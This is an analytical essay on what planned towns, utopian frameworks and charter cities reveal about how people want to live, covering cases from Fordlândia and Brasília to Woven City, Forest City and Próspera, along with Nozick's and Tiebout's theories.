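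In December 1930 Ford's managers replaced waiter service in the dining hall with a cafeteria queue. The workers rioted, smashed the time clocks and drove the managers to their boats. The plantation itself failed because the managers had planted the rubber trees close together, which let a leaf fungus spread and ruin them. Wild rubber trees in the Amazon grow far apart, which limits the fungus. In 1945 the company sold its Amazon plantations to Brazil for about $250,000, after spending around $20 million on them.

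The fungus would have killed the trees whether or not the workers liked living as Ford wanted, so the sale is not evidence about that way of life. The riot is some evidence, although the workers also had complaints about pay and food. They had come for Ford's wages without accepting his ideas about how to eat, dance and spend the day.

The English reformer Ebenezer Howard relied less on controlling people's habits. In 1898 he proposed "garden cities" of about 32,000 people, surrounded by farmland. A company would buy cheap rural land and keep it. Rents would rise as people arrived, and the increase would pay for the town's services after investors received a limited return. In 1903 Howard's supporters bought land for the first garden city, Letchworth, in Hertfordshire. The company was slow to make a profit, but residents came. It let them vote on whether to have pubs. They voted against them,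 and the ban lasted until another vote in 1958. Saltaire also banned pubs, but Letchworth's votes are much better evidence that residents wanted the ban.

Planners in many countries copied Letchworth, and it influenced the new towns Britain built after the Second World War. But they usually copied the cottages, trees and green belt, and seldom the common ownership of land, which Howard considered essential. So the design's popularity shows that people like gardens, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would like Howard's form of property. There is some evidence of that from Letchworth itself, where the council and residents campaigned against a private company that took control of the estate in 1960, and Parliament transferred the land to a public corporation.

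### Scott's explanation

The American political scientist James Scott tried to explain why ambitious plans so often go wrong in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His account goes roughly like this:

1. Officials can't tax, supply or govern people they can't count, so they describe society in a few simple categories. Scott calls this making it "legible".
2. Planners then rebuild the place to fit the categories, confident that science has shown them how people should live.
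3. The categories leave out practical local knowledge, such as when it is too hot to work. Scott calls this knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for cunning.
4. A powerful government can carry on regardless, and residents are too weak to make it correct the plan.

His introductory example is forestry. German foresters who cared mainly about timber replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, and the plan seemed to work for decades. Later generations often grew poorly, partly because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy.

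Scott's main example of a city is Brasília, which Brazil built as its new capital in under four years and opened in 1960. The planner, Lúcio Costa, separated homes, offices and shops. He put most residents in similar apartment blocks, grouped into large "superblocks" with their own schools and green space. Fast roads replaced ordinary streets, so there were few corners or small squares where people might meet by chance. Scott relies on the anthropologist James Holston, who found that residents invented a word, *brasilite*, for their malaise at living without street life. Costa meant the shops to face the superblocks, but shopkeepers put their entrances on the road, where people were used to finding shops.

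The biggest omission in the plan for Brasília was the people who built the city. Officials expected tens of thousands of construction workers to go home afterwards. Many wanted to stay, so they occupied land, protested and won the right to settle in new towns outside the centre. By 1980 three-quarters of Brasília's people lived in settlements the plan had not provided for, while the planned city had less than half the population its designers expected.

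This fits Scott's account well, except that the workers corrected the plan. Like Ford's employees, they had never accepted the designer's idea of who they were. But they fought to stay in the city, which suggests that they valued its jobs and services even though Costa had given them nowhere to live.

### Did Scott choose failures?

Critics object that Scott set out to explain disasters and so picked cases that had ended badly. Suppose 20 of 100 towns built by planners with sweeping powers fail, and so do 20 of 100 towns built by planners with little power. Someone who studied only the first 20 failures would find a powerful planner every time, even though such planners had made failure no more likely. Scott thought the danger came from all four conditions together, and he did not claim that all planning fails. But to show that the combination is dangerous, he would need to compare his cases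 with towns that met the same conditions and turned out well.

Singapore may be such a case. From 1960 a powerful government moved much of the population from villages and crowded shophouses into standardised tower blocks, giving people little chance to refuse. Most Singaporeans still live in public housing, and in a government survey in 2018 more than nine in ten households were satisfied with their flats. Some of this satisfaction may come from residents adapting to what they were given, and private housing costs far more. Scott could also reply that Singapore's planners had to win elections, surveyed residents regularly and changed later estates in response. If so, the case supports his view that correction matters, but it shows that a government can collect much of the information it needs without letting residents control the plan.

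Many people have come to value Brasília too. Flats in the original superblocks are expensive, and residents like the trees, the quiet and the safe places for children to play. But these are the people who wanted to stay and could afford to. Families who hated the place have had decades to leave, so the views of today's residents don't show how the first ones felt.

A designer can also learn from what residents change. In the 1920s the architect Le Corbusier built about fifty plain, flat-roofed houses for workers at Pessac, near Bordeaux. The residents later added pitched roofs, shutters and ornaments, made the wide windows smaller and enclosed terraces to gain a room. Philippe Boudon, who studied the houses in the 1960s, argued that their simple structure had made the changes easy. The alterations showed which parts of the design residents disliked enough to spend money changing, even though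 a survey might have found them fairly satisfied overall. If the landlord had forbidden alterations, the houses would have looked more successful because these dislikes would have stayed hidden.

### Woven City and Toronto

Toyota built Woven City on the site of a former car factory at the foot of Mount Fuji, and openly presents the town as a laboratory. It opened in September 2025 and is run by a Toyota subsidiary. Since April 2026 it has had 100 residents in 50 households, and the company expects about 300 residents eventually, according to ecomento's *Toyota startet erste Projektphase in Modellstadt Woven City* (2026).

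By September 2026, 31 companies and other "Inventors" had joined Toyota's Woven City, according to 24tv.ua's *Що тестують у місті майбутнього Toyota Woven City*. About 160 people from 80 households were taking part in trials, though some lived in the surrounding area. Eleven households had tried robots that tidy up and carry things, using them for more than 1,000 different tasks. A coffee company was graphing more than 300 measurements of people's behaviour and planned to study how different coffees affect concentration. The largest project is a safety system that links people, vehicles and infrastructure to prevent accidents. In October 2026, Toyota was starting to build the town's second phase and taking the safety system onto public roads, according to iMagazine's *Poligon Toyoty wychodzi poza mury* (2026).

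Toyota's model town is a sensible place to test whether a robot can put away a jumper in a real bedroom, but it is a weaker way to learn how people want to live, partly because of how Toyota recruits residents. The first residents were largely employees of Toyota's companies and their families. In August 2026 Toyota began inviting applications from elsewhere in Shizuoka Prefecture for about 25 households to live there for two years from March 2027, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Futuristic City Begins Recruiting Residents*. People who apply probably like new technology more than their neighbours do. The fixed term also makes it hard to learn from who stays, because even a family that loves the town may have to leave when the two years end. Toyota would learn more from a family that left after six months.

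Refusals could be just as useful. If Toyota published how many households turned down each device, and why, outsiders could learn something about how much these families value privacy or doing their own chores. But residents can send back a robot more easily than they can avoid a camera at a crossroads. The town's AI system combines camera images with data about behaviour, and Dnews' *Η Toyota και η Woven by Toyota παρουσιάζουν νέες τεχνολογίες AI* describes a data-handling framework meant to respect residents' preferences and privacy.

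In Toronto, people objected to a planned neighbourhood before anyone had built any of it. In 2017 a public agency chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan Quayside, a 12-acre waterfront district. The company proposed wooden towers, heated pavements, delivery robots in tunnels and sensors to record how people used the streets. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in 2018 because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data would immediately remove identifying details. Local campaigners and a civil liberties group also fought the plan. In 2019 Sidewalk Labs asked for influence over a much larger area, and the agency made it return to the original 12 acres and give up its proposed trust for governing the data.

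The company withdrew in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Opponents claimed a victory, but nobody can be sure whether the pandemic, the opposition or both ended the plan. The concessions of 2019 are clearer evidence of the opposition's influence, because the company made them while it still wanted to build. They show that an argument can reveal some of what people value before anyone moves in, but not whether residents would have minded the sensors after a year. Many might have stopped noticing them. In 2022 the agency chose other developers for Quayside, with a plan centred on housing and green space.

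### Forest City

Forest City, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is much larger than either project. The Chinese developer Country Garden and a Malaysian partner planned homes for 700,000 people on artificial islands near Singapore. The developers presented the $100 billion project in 2016 as a paradise for all humanity, according to La Nación's *Forest City, la ciudad fantasma con rascacielos vacíos* (2026). They sold about 15,000 of a planned 250,000 homes that year, but China was already making it harder to take money abroad. The World Economic Forum's *China is building a city bigger than Washington on 4 islands* (2017) reported fears that Forest City would become a ghost city. The pandemic and Country Garden's debts followed. The company has built only 15–20% of the original plan, according to Mondo's *Trebao je biti raj za 700.000 ljudi*, which also mentions residents who say more people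 have been moving in lately.

Reported figures for Forest City's population range from below 5,000 to 23,000. In 2024 Forest City's own figure was 9,000, according to Business Insider. The Forest City Special Financial Zone's April 2026 press release, *Forest City Malaysia 2026*, claims close to 20,000 in one place and more than 15,000 in another. A salesman quoted in Стандарт's *Лъскавият град призрак* says the company teaches staff to tell customers 23,000, but the real number is below 5,000. The press release also says buyers have taken about 80% of the 26,000 finished homes, or about 20,800. If that figure and the salesman's are both right, there is fewer than one resident for every four homes sold.

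Forest City sold more flats than it filled, so its sales are weak evidence that people wanted to live there. One early investor bought five flats and now regrets it. He could hardly have meant to live in all of them, so he presumably expected prices to rise. A designer who wanted to know whether people liked living there would have learned more by renting out a few hundred flats on short leases and counting renewals. The BBC's *Forest City* describes a couple who rented the only occupied flat on their floor and planned to leave as soon as they could.

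Owners have found it harder to leave. Digi24's *Stațiunea de lux care a devenit o „insulă blestemată”* describes families from China who went home during the pandemic and couldn't sell their flats. Empty flats also attracted criminals. In July 2026 police arrested 335 people in raids on two online fraud operations. At one of them, bosses had told workers never to leave the building. Forest City has tried to attract legitimate newcomers with low taxes, and it has housed the Network School, a startup society. In September 2026 it was still courting investors and trying to shed its reputation as a ghost town, according to CNA's *Scams, illegal businesses pose new setback for Johor’s Forest City revival* (2026).

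Some residents of Forest City are glad they came. Maggie Gao moved there from Beijing with her husband and son in 2019 and recently gave up a job in technology to open a café by the sea. She told reporters that life is much slower than in Chinese cities and that the family is happy to stay. Her choice is evidence that Forest City can suit someone, but she is praising a nearly empty town, not the crowded one the developers were trying to build.

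## Can free movement among communities discover good institutions?

A designer can learn from the people who leave a town only if they have somewhere else to go. If people could move freely among hundreds of communities with different rules, they would leave the bad ones for the good ones, and nobody would need to know in advance which were which. Robert Nozick defends a version of this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that also contains his experience machine.

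### Nozick's framework

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it, but everyone you put there can also imagine a world of their own and leave for it. He calls a world that people can leave in this way an "association". An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather live in and believe would last.

You couldn't be a tyrant in a stable association, because your subjects would all move to a copy of it without you. More generally, no group of members of a stable association could do better by leaving together. Nozick infers that associations would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Suppose your presence is worth 50 a year to the other people in a village, so they won't give up more than that to have you. If they offer only 30, another village that values you equally can offer 40, and the bidding continues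 until you get about 50. So each person receives roughly what their membership is worth to the others, unless all the members accept a different rule, such as equal shares.

Nozick also forbids you to design people who want above all to live in your world. Otherwise you could fill it with contented slaves who would never choose to leave. He admits that he hasn't proved that stable associations exist. For example, if a community of n people had a total welfare of n², each member's share would be n, and everyone would keep leaving for larger communities.

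Real life differs from the fantasy in four ways:

- People can't create the neighbours they want, and too few actual people may want to live in a particular kind of community.
- Communities affect one another, so they need defences and a way to settle disputes.
- It costs money and effort to find out about other communities and to move.
- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

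Nozick therefore proposes a more modest arrangement, which he calls the framework. Anyone may found a community, and people may join any community that accepts them and leave when they choose. A central authority stops communities from invading one another and protects the right to leave. Within these limits, a community can be as strict as its members agree to make it. For example, a kibbutz may forbid members to keep their own salaries. Nozick concedes that coming close to an ideal can be worse than departing from it altogether, so the appeal of the fantasy doesn't show that the framework is good. He gives three arguments for the framework.

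Nozick's first argument is that people differ. He lists three dozen of them, including Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and the anarchist Emma Goldman, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. His next argument is that goods conflict. Nobody can have both complete security and constant adventure, and people who value both may want them in different proportions. With many communities to choose from, each person can look for the one closest to the mixture she wants.

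Nozick's last argument would apply even if one society were best for everybody, because somebody would still have to find out what it was like. One method is a "design device", in which people work out what the best society would be and then build it. He compares them to cavemen planning together the best possible society for all time. The alternative is a "filter device", which starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. A filter requires less knowledge, since people can often recognise a defect without being able to describe a perfect society.

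In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by trying them and leaving or changing those they dislike. Founders can copy the communities that survive and change whatever annoyed their members. People can also remember a rejected idea and try it again when conditions change, which natural selection can't easily do. Nozick insists that "all ideas must be tried out (and not merely simulated on a computer)". He thinks a working society will differ from even the most detailed plan of it.

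The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* entry describes Nozick's framework as a version of Mill's experiments in living that relies more on a market in communities. But the market provides less information than Mill wanted. If a hundred people leave a commune, we know they preferred to live elsewhere, but not whether they objected to common property or to damp houses.

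In 1978 Nozick treated the kibbutz as a fair test of how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonable alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calculated that about 6% of adult Israelis had chosen it. But kibbutzim screened applicants and their members had no savings, so membership is a poor measure of how many people wanted that life.

### Sorting and copying

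The American economist Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, applied a similar idea to ordinary suburbs. He wanted to know how a government could discover how much people value public goods such as parks and policing. If it asks them, they have a reason to understate what these things are worth to them, in the hope that others will pay. Tiebout pointed out that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family that cares about education, for example, may pick a town that spends heavily on schools. His model makes seven assumptions:

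1. People have fixed preferences and move to whichever town suits them best.
2. They know what every town offers and what it charges in taxes.
3. There are many towns.
4. Nobody has to live near a job. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm another town.
6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident. A town of 13,000 might need 500 yards of beach, for example, and have little room for more people.
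7. Towns below their ideal size recruit residents, towns above it try to lose some, and the rest try to stay as they are.

Under the first two assumptions, residents already know what they want and where to get it, so they can find a suitable town by moving but can't learn from the move whether they want the right things. Nozick's framework is closer to a value experiment because he expects people to join communities without knowing how life there will turn out.

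The last assumption raises a different problem. Tiebout says that a town can keep its population steady through zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors". In 1950s America, such agreements often kept black families out. He gives Levittown, near New York, as an example of a suburb that needed more residents, but its developer refused to sell houses to black buyers. Levittown's growth is therefore some evidence of what white families wanted, but not of what black families would have chosen.

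The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described a way of learning from communities that doesn't require anyone to move. In 1932 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that forbade selling ice without a licence. Brandeis dissented, writing that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. Other states could then copy whatever worked. Cai and Treisman (2007) note in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that lawyers and judges have since used his remark to defend letting states set their own policies on matters such as assisted suicide and medical marijuana.

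When people move to communities that suit them, copying another community's rules can become less useful. Suppose people who love quiet gather in one town and people who love parties gather in another. Each town may thrive under its own rules, but that success gives neither town a reason to adopt the other's rules.

### When moving is expensive

Suppose an old town has 9,000 households and a new town has 1,000. The new town is better run, and living there would be worth $1,000 a year more to every household. Households in the old town plan ten years ahead, so each would gain $10,000 by moving. But selling a house, changing jobs and leaving friends behind is as bad as losing $12,000. Nobody moves, so the old town keeps 90% of the population, and anyone who judged the towns by their size would wrongly conclude that the old one is better.

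Some people can move more easily than others. If a quarter of the old town's households are childless renters who could move for $4,000, these 2,250 households will leave, but the old town will still have 6,750 households to the new town's 3,250. The old town could then become worse by almost another $200 a year without losing anyone else, because the gain from moving would still be below $12,000. If it instead reformed and became $300 a year better than the new town, none of the renters would return, because they would pay $4,000 to gain $3,000.

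Families arriving from elsewhere would be more informative to watch, because they have to pay for a move whichever town they choose. If they know both towns, they will pick the better one. House prices can also reveal a difference that population figures don't show. If the new town has no room to build, people who want to live there will bid up its rents by as much as $1,000 a year, even though its population hardly changes.

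Tiebout recognised that moving costs make his model less accurate. He imagined that lifeguards win a pay rise, so taxes go up in every town with a beach. Residents who never swim must decide whether the tax they would save is worth the cost of moving inland. If it isn't, they stay and keep paying for lifeguards they don't want, and an observer may wrongly conclude that they are keen swimmers.

A few movers may still be enough. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which uses a survey of more than 500 households, argues that markets depend on the minority of customers who compare suppliers. If towns have to compete for well-informed movers, everyone else benefits too, provided they want the same things as the movers. But the movers in my example are childless renters, and the old town might try to win them back by building small flats and bars while neglecting its schools.

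Nozick agrees that it is much easier not to join a community than to leave one after making friends and putting down roots there. He suggests that people should join only under a contract that compensates them if the community later changes its rules. A payment of $3,000 would reduce the cost of leaving the old town from $12,000 to $9,000, and families would then move for a gain of $10,000. Such contracts would therefore protect members and make population a better guide to quality. But a contract would compensate families only for the changes it covered, and few people can list beforehand every change they would mind. Children don't sign contracts, so they need other protection.

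### Why communities may wait for someone else to experiment

Even if moving cost nothing, somebody would have to start the communities worth moving to. The American legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to let other states take the risks. If a new policy fails elsewhere, they have lost nothing, and if it succeeds, they can copy it.

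Suppose two towns are each considering a new way of running their schools. A trial costs 6, including the disruption if it goes wrong, and has an even chance of success. A successful method is worth 10 to each town, because one can copy it from the other for free. A trial therefore brings each town 5 on average, before the cost. Running the trial in both towns would teach them nothing more.

| | Town B runs a trial | Town B waits |
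|---|---|---|
| **Town A runs a trial** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −1, B: 5 |
| **Town A waits** | A: 5, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Towns A and B each do better by waiting, whatever the other does. So neither runs a trial, although one trial would leave them better off by a combined 4. With ten towns, a single trial would produce a net gain of 44, but each town would still prefer to wait.

If the two towns agreed to split the cost, each would gain 2. A central government could also offer a prize of 2 for running a trial. A town that expected its neighbour to wait would then gain 1 by going ahead, though both might still delay, each hoping the other would go first.

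Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, add that free-riding can affect which policies communities try. In their model, districts would learn most from one another if they tried similar policies, but they try different ones. If district A's trial is useful to district B, B will probably copy it instead of running a trial that A could learn from. A therefore has a reason to test something B can't use, such as a teaching method that works only in A's tiny classes. So districts with many unusual policies may be learning less from one another than they seem to.

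Callander and Harstad propose letting districts experiment first and then having the central government make their policies more alike. This creates a tournament in which each district wants its policy to become the national one, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose something the others could accept. They also consider prizes, intellectual property rights, and how much of one another's results districts should be able to see.

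These remedies work better for school timetables than for ways of life. It would be hard to charge people for copying the way a commune holds its meetings, and keeping the results secret would prevent others from learning from them. A tournament would also end the losing ways of life, even if they suited some people very well. Nozick doesn't think anyone has a duty to experiment. He grants that a tax on people who don't innovate might produce more innovation, but he wants them to be "free to stagnate".

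Free-riding is probably a smaller problem among founders who believe in what they are doing. A mayor may resent a neighbour who copies her policy without contributing anything, but John Humphrey Noyes, who founded the Oneida Community, would have been delighted if other towns had copied it. But such founders usually want to prove their values right, and they are unlikely to test a value they only suspect is good.

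### Objections to the framework

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. "Imperialistic" utopians would force everyone to live in the same way, "missionary" utopians hope to persuade everyone to do so, and "existential" utopians are content to live by their ideals among willing companions. His framework has room for missionaries but not for imperialists, so, like MacAskill's morally exploratory world, it isn't neutral between all visions of a good society. The libertarian writer Max Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, suspects that most people with political opinions are imperialists, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

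Nozick wanted this argument not to depend on his theory of individual rights, so he can't simply reply that conquest violates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could exclude imperialists because force interferes with learning. I think force does interfere with learning, even though a fight would show which communities could defend themselves. A war between Athens and Sparta can show which has the better army, but people who want to compare life in the two cities need both to survive.

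Unequal wealth is a harder problem. By Nozick's own reasoning, no association will admit someone who takes more from it than she gives, so a person who needs expensive care may have a right to leave any community but find none that will admit her. Nozick replies that what a person gets from a community can be worth far more to her than what the others give up to provide it, as when she enjoys their company, but this isn't true of nursing. Members could also agree to share equally, but in his thought experiment anyone who disagrees will leave, and many of the most skilled members of the kibbutzim did leave.

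A central authority could give poorer people money to move. This would improve the filter, because a community that treated them badly would then lose members. Nozick rejects compulsory redistribution between communities, but someone can accept his argument for filter devices without accepting his view of property.

Communities can also look good because some of the harm they do falls on outsiders. A town that dumps sewage in a river may have low taxes and happy residents, while people move away from the town downstream. Tiebout gives the milder example of a town that benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease. He accepts that larger authorities should handle some of these effects, and Nozick would have the central authority settle disputes that communities couldn't resolve peacefully. To settle them, the authority has to decide what counts as harm. Nozick says that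 merely knowing distant strangers live in an offensive way doesn't harm anyone. Many religious believers would disagree, so the authority would again have to take sides.

Some values concern how everyone lives. A person who wants all human beings to treat one another as family can't get what she wants by founding a village, and an opponent of slavery isn't satisfied once her own town has abolished it. Nozick answers that people may try to unite the world by persuasion but have no right to impose unity on others. He also wouldn't let a community enslave people who hadn't agreed to it. But if someone thinks justice requires equality across a whole country, a few egalitarian villages don't give her even a small version of what she values. Nozick also notes that a voluntary experiment may fail only because of unjust laws in the society around it.

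Perhaps the most basic objection is that the framework judges a community by whether its members want to be there. In *What is Utopia?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher imagines a mother who always wanted to be a dancer and bullied her child into wanting the same. A world in which the child becomes a dancer satisfies the child's preference but may not be the best world for the child. Danaher suggests counting only authentic preferences, then points out that nobody agrees on how to identify them. All preferences have causes, and people will disagree about whether a given upbringing was education or brainwashing.

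Danaher reports three replies by the philosopher Ralf Bader in defense of judging a utopia by its members' own standards. First, Bader says this approach makes Nozick's theory distinctive, since any other standard would revive old disputes about what is valuable. That makes the theory interesting but doesn't show that it is true. Second, he argues that whatever is objectively best for people should be something they could endorse. But they could also endorse many things that are bad for them. Third, he argues that utopians have so often been disastrously wrong that we should be humble about our own standards and let people experiment. This is a good reason to allow many communities, but it doesn't mean that a popular community must be good. Nozick concedes that even in his thought experiment, all the members of a world might agree on an atrocious principle.

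### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than Nozick in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Nozick's central authority enforces a single account of people's rights, but Kukathas doubts that people will ever agree on what justice requires, and he doesn't want any authority to impose one answer. He cares most that people can live by their consciences and leave groups whose demands they can't accept, and he accepts that the groups themselves may be thoroughly illiberal.

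Kukathas maintains that someone can be free to leave even if she would lose a great deal by leaving. Critics reply that this freedom is worth little to a woman with no money and no friends outside her community. If Kukathas is right, the families who stayed in the old town because moving would have cost $12,000 were free to leave, but they all thought the other town was better.

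## What have charter cities, seasteads and startup societies tested so far?

Founders in Nozick's framework need land to build on, but existing states claim almost all of it. The economist Paul Romer (2009) suggested that governments set some aside for charter cities with their own laws. In *Why the World Needs Charter Cities*, he asked whether Guantánamo Bay could become the next Hong Kong.

### Romer's proposal

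Romer thought that bad rules keep many countries poor, and that starting a new city under good rules would be easier than reforming an old one. In an interview, NYU DRI's *Paul Romer on Charter Cities* (2009), he says that every version of the idea needs unoccupied land and a charter, and he expects people and money to follow. In answers for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, he describes three roles. A host nation provides the land, the residents come from a source nation, and a guarantor nation makes sure the charter is respected. A single country, such as India, could play all three roles. Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) adds that the guarantor would supply capital and expect a safe return.

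The guarantor is there because people will invest in a city, or move their families there, only if they expect its rules to last. A government that has often broken its promises can't reassure them with another promise.

Romer's first opportunity was in Madagascar, where President Marc Ravalomanana liked the idea. But his government had also been negotiating to lease a vast area of farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo. Anger about that deal contributed to the protests that drove Ravalomanana from office in March 2009, and Romer's plan went no further.

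Honduras came next. A coup in 2009 had isolated the country, and Porfirio Lobo's government was looking for foreign investors. In 2011 Congress changed the constitution to allow "special development regions". Fernando García Rodríguez, who later led another Honduran government's campaign against such zones, told the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria that Romer's conditions were a code of ethics, a board of eminent people to enforce it, thinly populated rural sites and a well-governed country as guarantor. The government didn't meet them. Romer left in 2012, complaining that officials had signed an agreement with private developers without telling the board he was supposed to chair.

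The Honduran Supreme Court then struck the scheme down. Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it, and in 2013 passed a revised law for "zones for employment and economic development", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. Romer's version remains untested, because nobody has lived in a new city whose charter a foreign government guaranteed.

### How much did Shenzhen's rules matter?

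Romer's main evidence was Hong Kong and its neighbour Shenzhen. In 1980 China made Shenzhen a special economic zone, where foreign companies could invest, pay less tax and hire workers on contracts. By official figures, the city's output rose from 270 million yuan in 1980 to 2.7 trillion in 2019, an average growth rate of 20.7% a year. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Prospectus On Próspera* argues that Shenzhen, Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore are rich because they have better laws and more competent administrators than their poorer neighbours, not because they have better people.

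All four examples are successes, so this argument has the opposite selection problem to Scott's collection of failures. China opened Shenzhen and three other special zones at about the same time, with similar privileges. One of the others, Shantou, is much further from Hong Kong, and its output in 2019 was about a tenth of Shenzhen's, so the rules can't fully explain Shenzhen's growth. Shenzhen also had Hong Kong's money and port next door, strong support from Beijing and millions of migrants. The urban planning scholar Marco Cremaschi, also writing in la diaria, thinks its success depended on political conditions that other countries could hardly reproduce.

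The economists Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) made a better comparison by following Chinese cities that received zones in different years between 1988 and 2010. They found that a major zone raised a city's output by about 20%. That is a large benefit, but Shenzhen's output grew by about as much in an average year.

Their estimate may understate what the first zones achieved, because by 1988 other Chinese cities had begun to adopt similar rules. The more places copy a successful trial, the fewer remain to show what would have happened without it. Still, Shenzhen is good evidence that freer trade and investment can make a poor place richer. It isn't evidence about political freedom, since the Communist Party governed Shenzhen throughout. The growth figures also don't show whether the young migrants who lived in factory dormitories thought the money was worth it.

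### How Próspera was meant to work

The most ambitious attempt since then is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Its developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., is registered in Delaware and led by Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan financier. Cremaschi reports that it began with about $120 million, partly from the Silicon Valley investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. *The Honduran ZEDE Law from Ideation to Action* (2022), published by supporters of such zones, calls it the first ZEDE to launch. The zone wrote its own rules, subject to review by a committee set up by the Honduran government. Próspera ZEDE's *Arbitration Statute 2019* (2019), for example, provides that it takes effect sixty days after the zone submits it unless the committee objects.

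According to Cremaschi, a company in the zone could pay as little as 1% of its revenue in tax, while the national rate was about 25%. These rates are hard to compare because companies elsewhere in Honduras normally pay the 25% on profit rather than revenue. A software firm that keeps 20 cents of every dollar as profit would owe 5 cents under the national rate and 1 cent in the zone. A grocer who keeps 4 cents would owe 1 cent under either. So the zone's tax favours firms with high profit margins, and their arrival is weak evidence that the zone suits grocers.

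The zone's approach to regulation is more original. For a business in an industry that governments usually regulate, such as medicine or finance, it works roughly like this:

1. The business chooses its rules. Próspera lets it adopt those of Honduras or another approved country, or propose its own and ask the zone to approve them. It can also do without detailed rules and accept stricter liability for any harm it causes. Cremaschi counts 36 legal systems to choose from.
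2. The business buys insurance. Frazee, who wrote the zone's guide to the subject, explains that the policy must cover deliberate wrongdoing as well as negligence.
3. Someone who suffers harm can take the business to arbitration.
4. If she wins, the insurer pays. It therefore has a reason to charge careless businesses more, or to refuse to insure them.

Insurers would then do some of the work that inspectors do elsewhere, but Próspera also requires every business to follow some common rules, including laws on labour, hazards and coral reefs.

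Researchers could have learned a lot by comparing injuries, prices and insurance premiums at clinics using Norwegian rules and clinics using rules they had written themselves, if both treated similar patients on the same island. But that would take many clinics, and businesses have to propose new rules first. In finance, the zone had approved only one set of rules proposed by a business by mid-2025, according to Próspera.

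The insurance requirements also limit what we could learn from premiums. Próspera requires cover of $60,000 a year for farming, construction and food businesses, and $3 million for mining and waste. Suppose a builder with the minimum cover causes an accident that does $1 million of harm. The insurer will pay at most $60,000, so it has little reason to inspect his scaffolding. The builder owes the rest but may not have it.

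Another weakness is that the bodies that would judge and insure claims are not independent of the zone. The law firm Aceris Law says that the zone's default arbitration provider is the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company. That company is also a claimant alongside Honduras Próspera in a case against the Honduran state, according to ICSID's record of *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*. Próspera names an affiliate of the zone's service provider as the insurer of last resort. If few people won damages, this might mean that businesses were careful, or that injured people didn't bring claims because they didn't expect a fair hearing.

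People have used the zone most boldly in medicine. Próspera says its rules can shorten medical research by up to 70% and that Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who hopes to live much longer than usual, had gene therapy there in 2024. García Rodríguez objects that researchers are working without the certificates other countries require. None of this shows whether the lighter rules are good for patients. Finding out would require comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients elsewhere.

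### What the company's figures show

On its website, Próspera claims more than 500 active companies and over 1,700 residents from 40 countries. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal en Honduras* reports Brimen's claim that the zone had about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak. All these figures come from the company. Cremaschi mentions just over 200 registered businesses, most of which operate online, and says the developers have finished only one residential building. They had planned for 38,000 inhabitants by 2030. The zone offers electronic residency, so many of the 1,700 residents presumably live elsewhere.

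Próspera could also be compared with the ordinary free zone for tourism that Roatán and the other Bay Islands have had since 2006. La Prensa's *Veinte años de Zolitur en Roatán* reports its director's figures of about 330 companies and 7,000 direct jobs. That is about 21 jobs per company, compared with six at Próspera's peak. The older zone covers all the islands and started much earlier, so these numbers don't show that its rules are better. But they suggest that the islands could attract employers without giving a developer its own courts.

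### The repeal and the dispute

Xiomara Castro became president of Honduras in 2022 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law that April. In La Prensa's *Zede Próspera demandará a Honduras por 10,000 millones de dólares* (2022), her minister Pedro Barquero argued for the government that the law had violated the constitution from the start, given investors too many tax breaks, and let Próspera become a state on top of the state.

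The company answered that Honduras had invited it to invest and promised it fifty years of legal stability. In December 2022 it began international arbitration under a trade agreement with the United States. According to El Periódico Honduras' *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022), it claimed up to $10.775 billion if it lost its whole investment. This was about ninety times the starting capital that Cremaschi reports, so most of it was presumably for profits the company had hoped to make. The company later reduced the claim to $1.63 billion. In Revista E&N's *Próspera ZEDE redujo 85 % el monto reclamado en arbitraje contra Honduras*, the state's lawyers call the reduction a sign that their case is strong, but their announcement doesn't give the company's reason for it.

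On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones were unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges agreed unanimously on this but voted eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, as if the zones had never been legal. Brimen argues that the constitution forbids retroactive laws except where they help a criminal defendant, and that the ZEDE law promised a transition of at least ten years. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos replies that the ban concerns punishments, not constitutional rulings. He points out that nobody has confiscated the investors' property and that they could carry on under ordinary Honduran law. But he accepts that they have grounds to seek compensation, since they invested while the law was in force.

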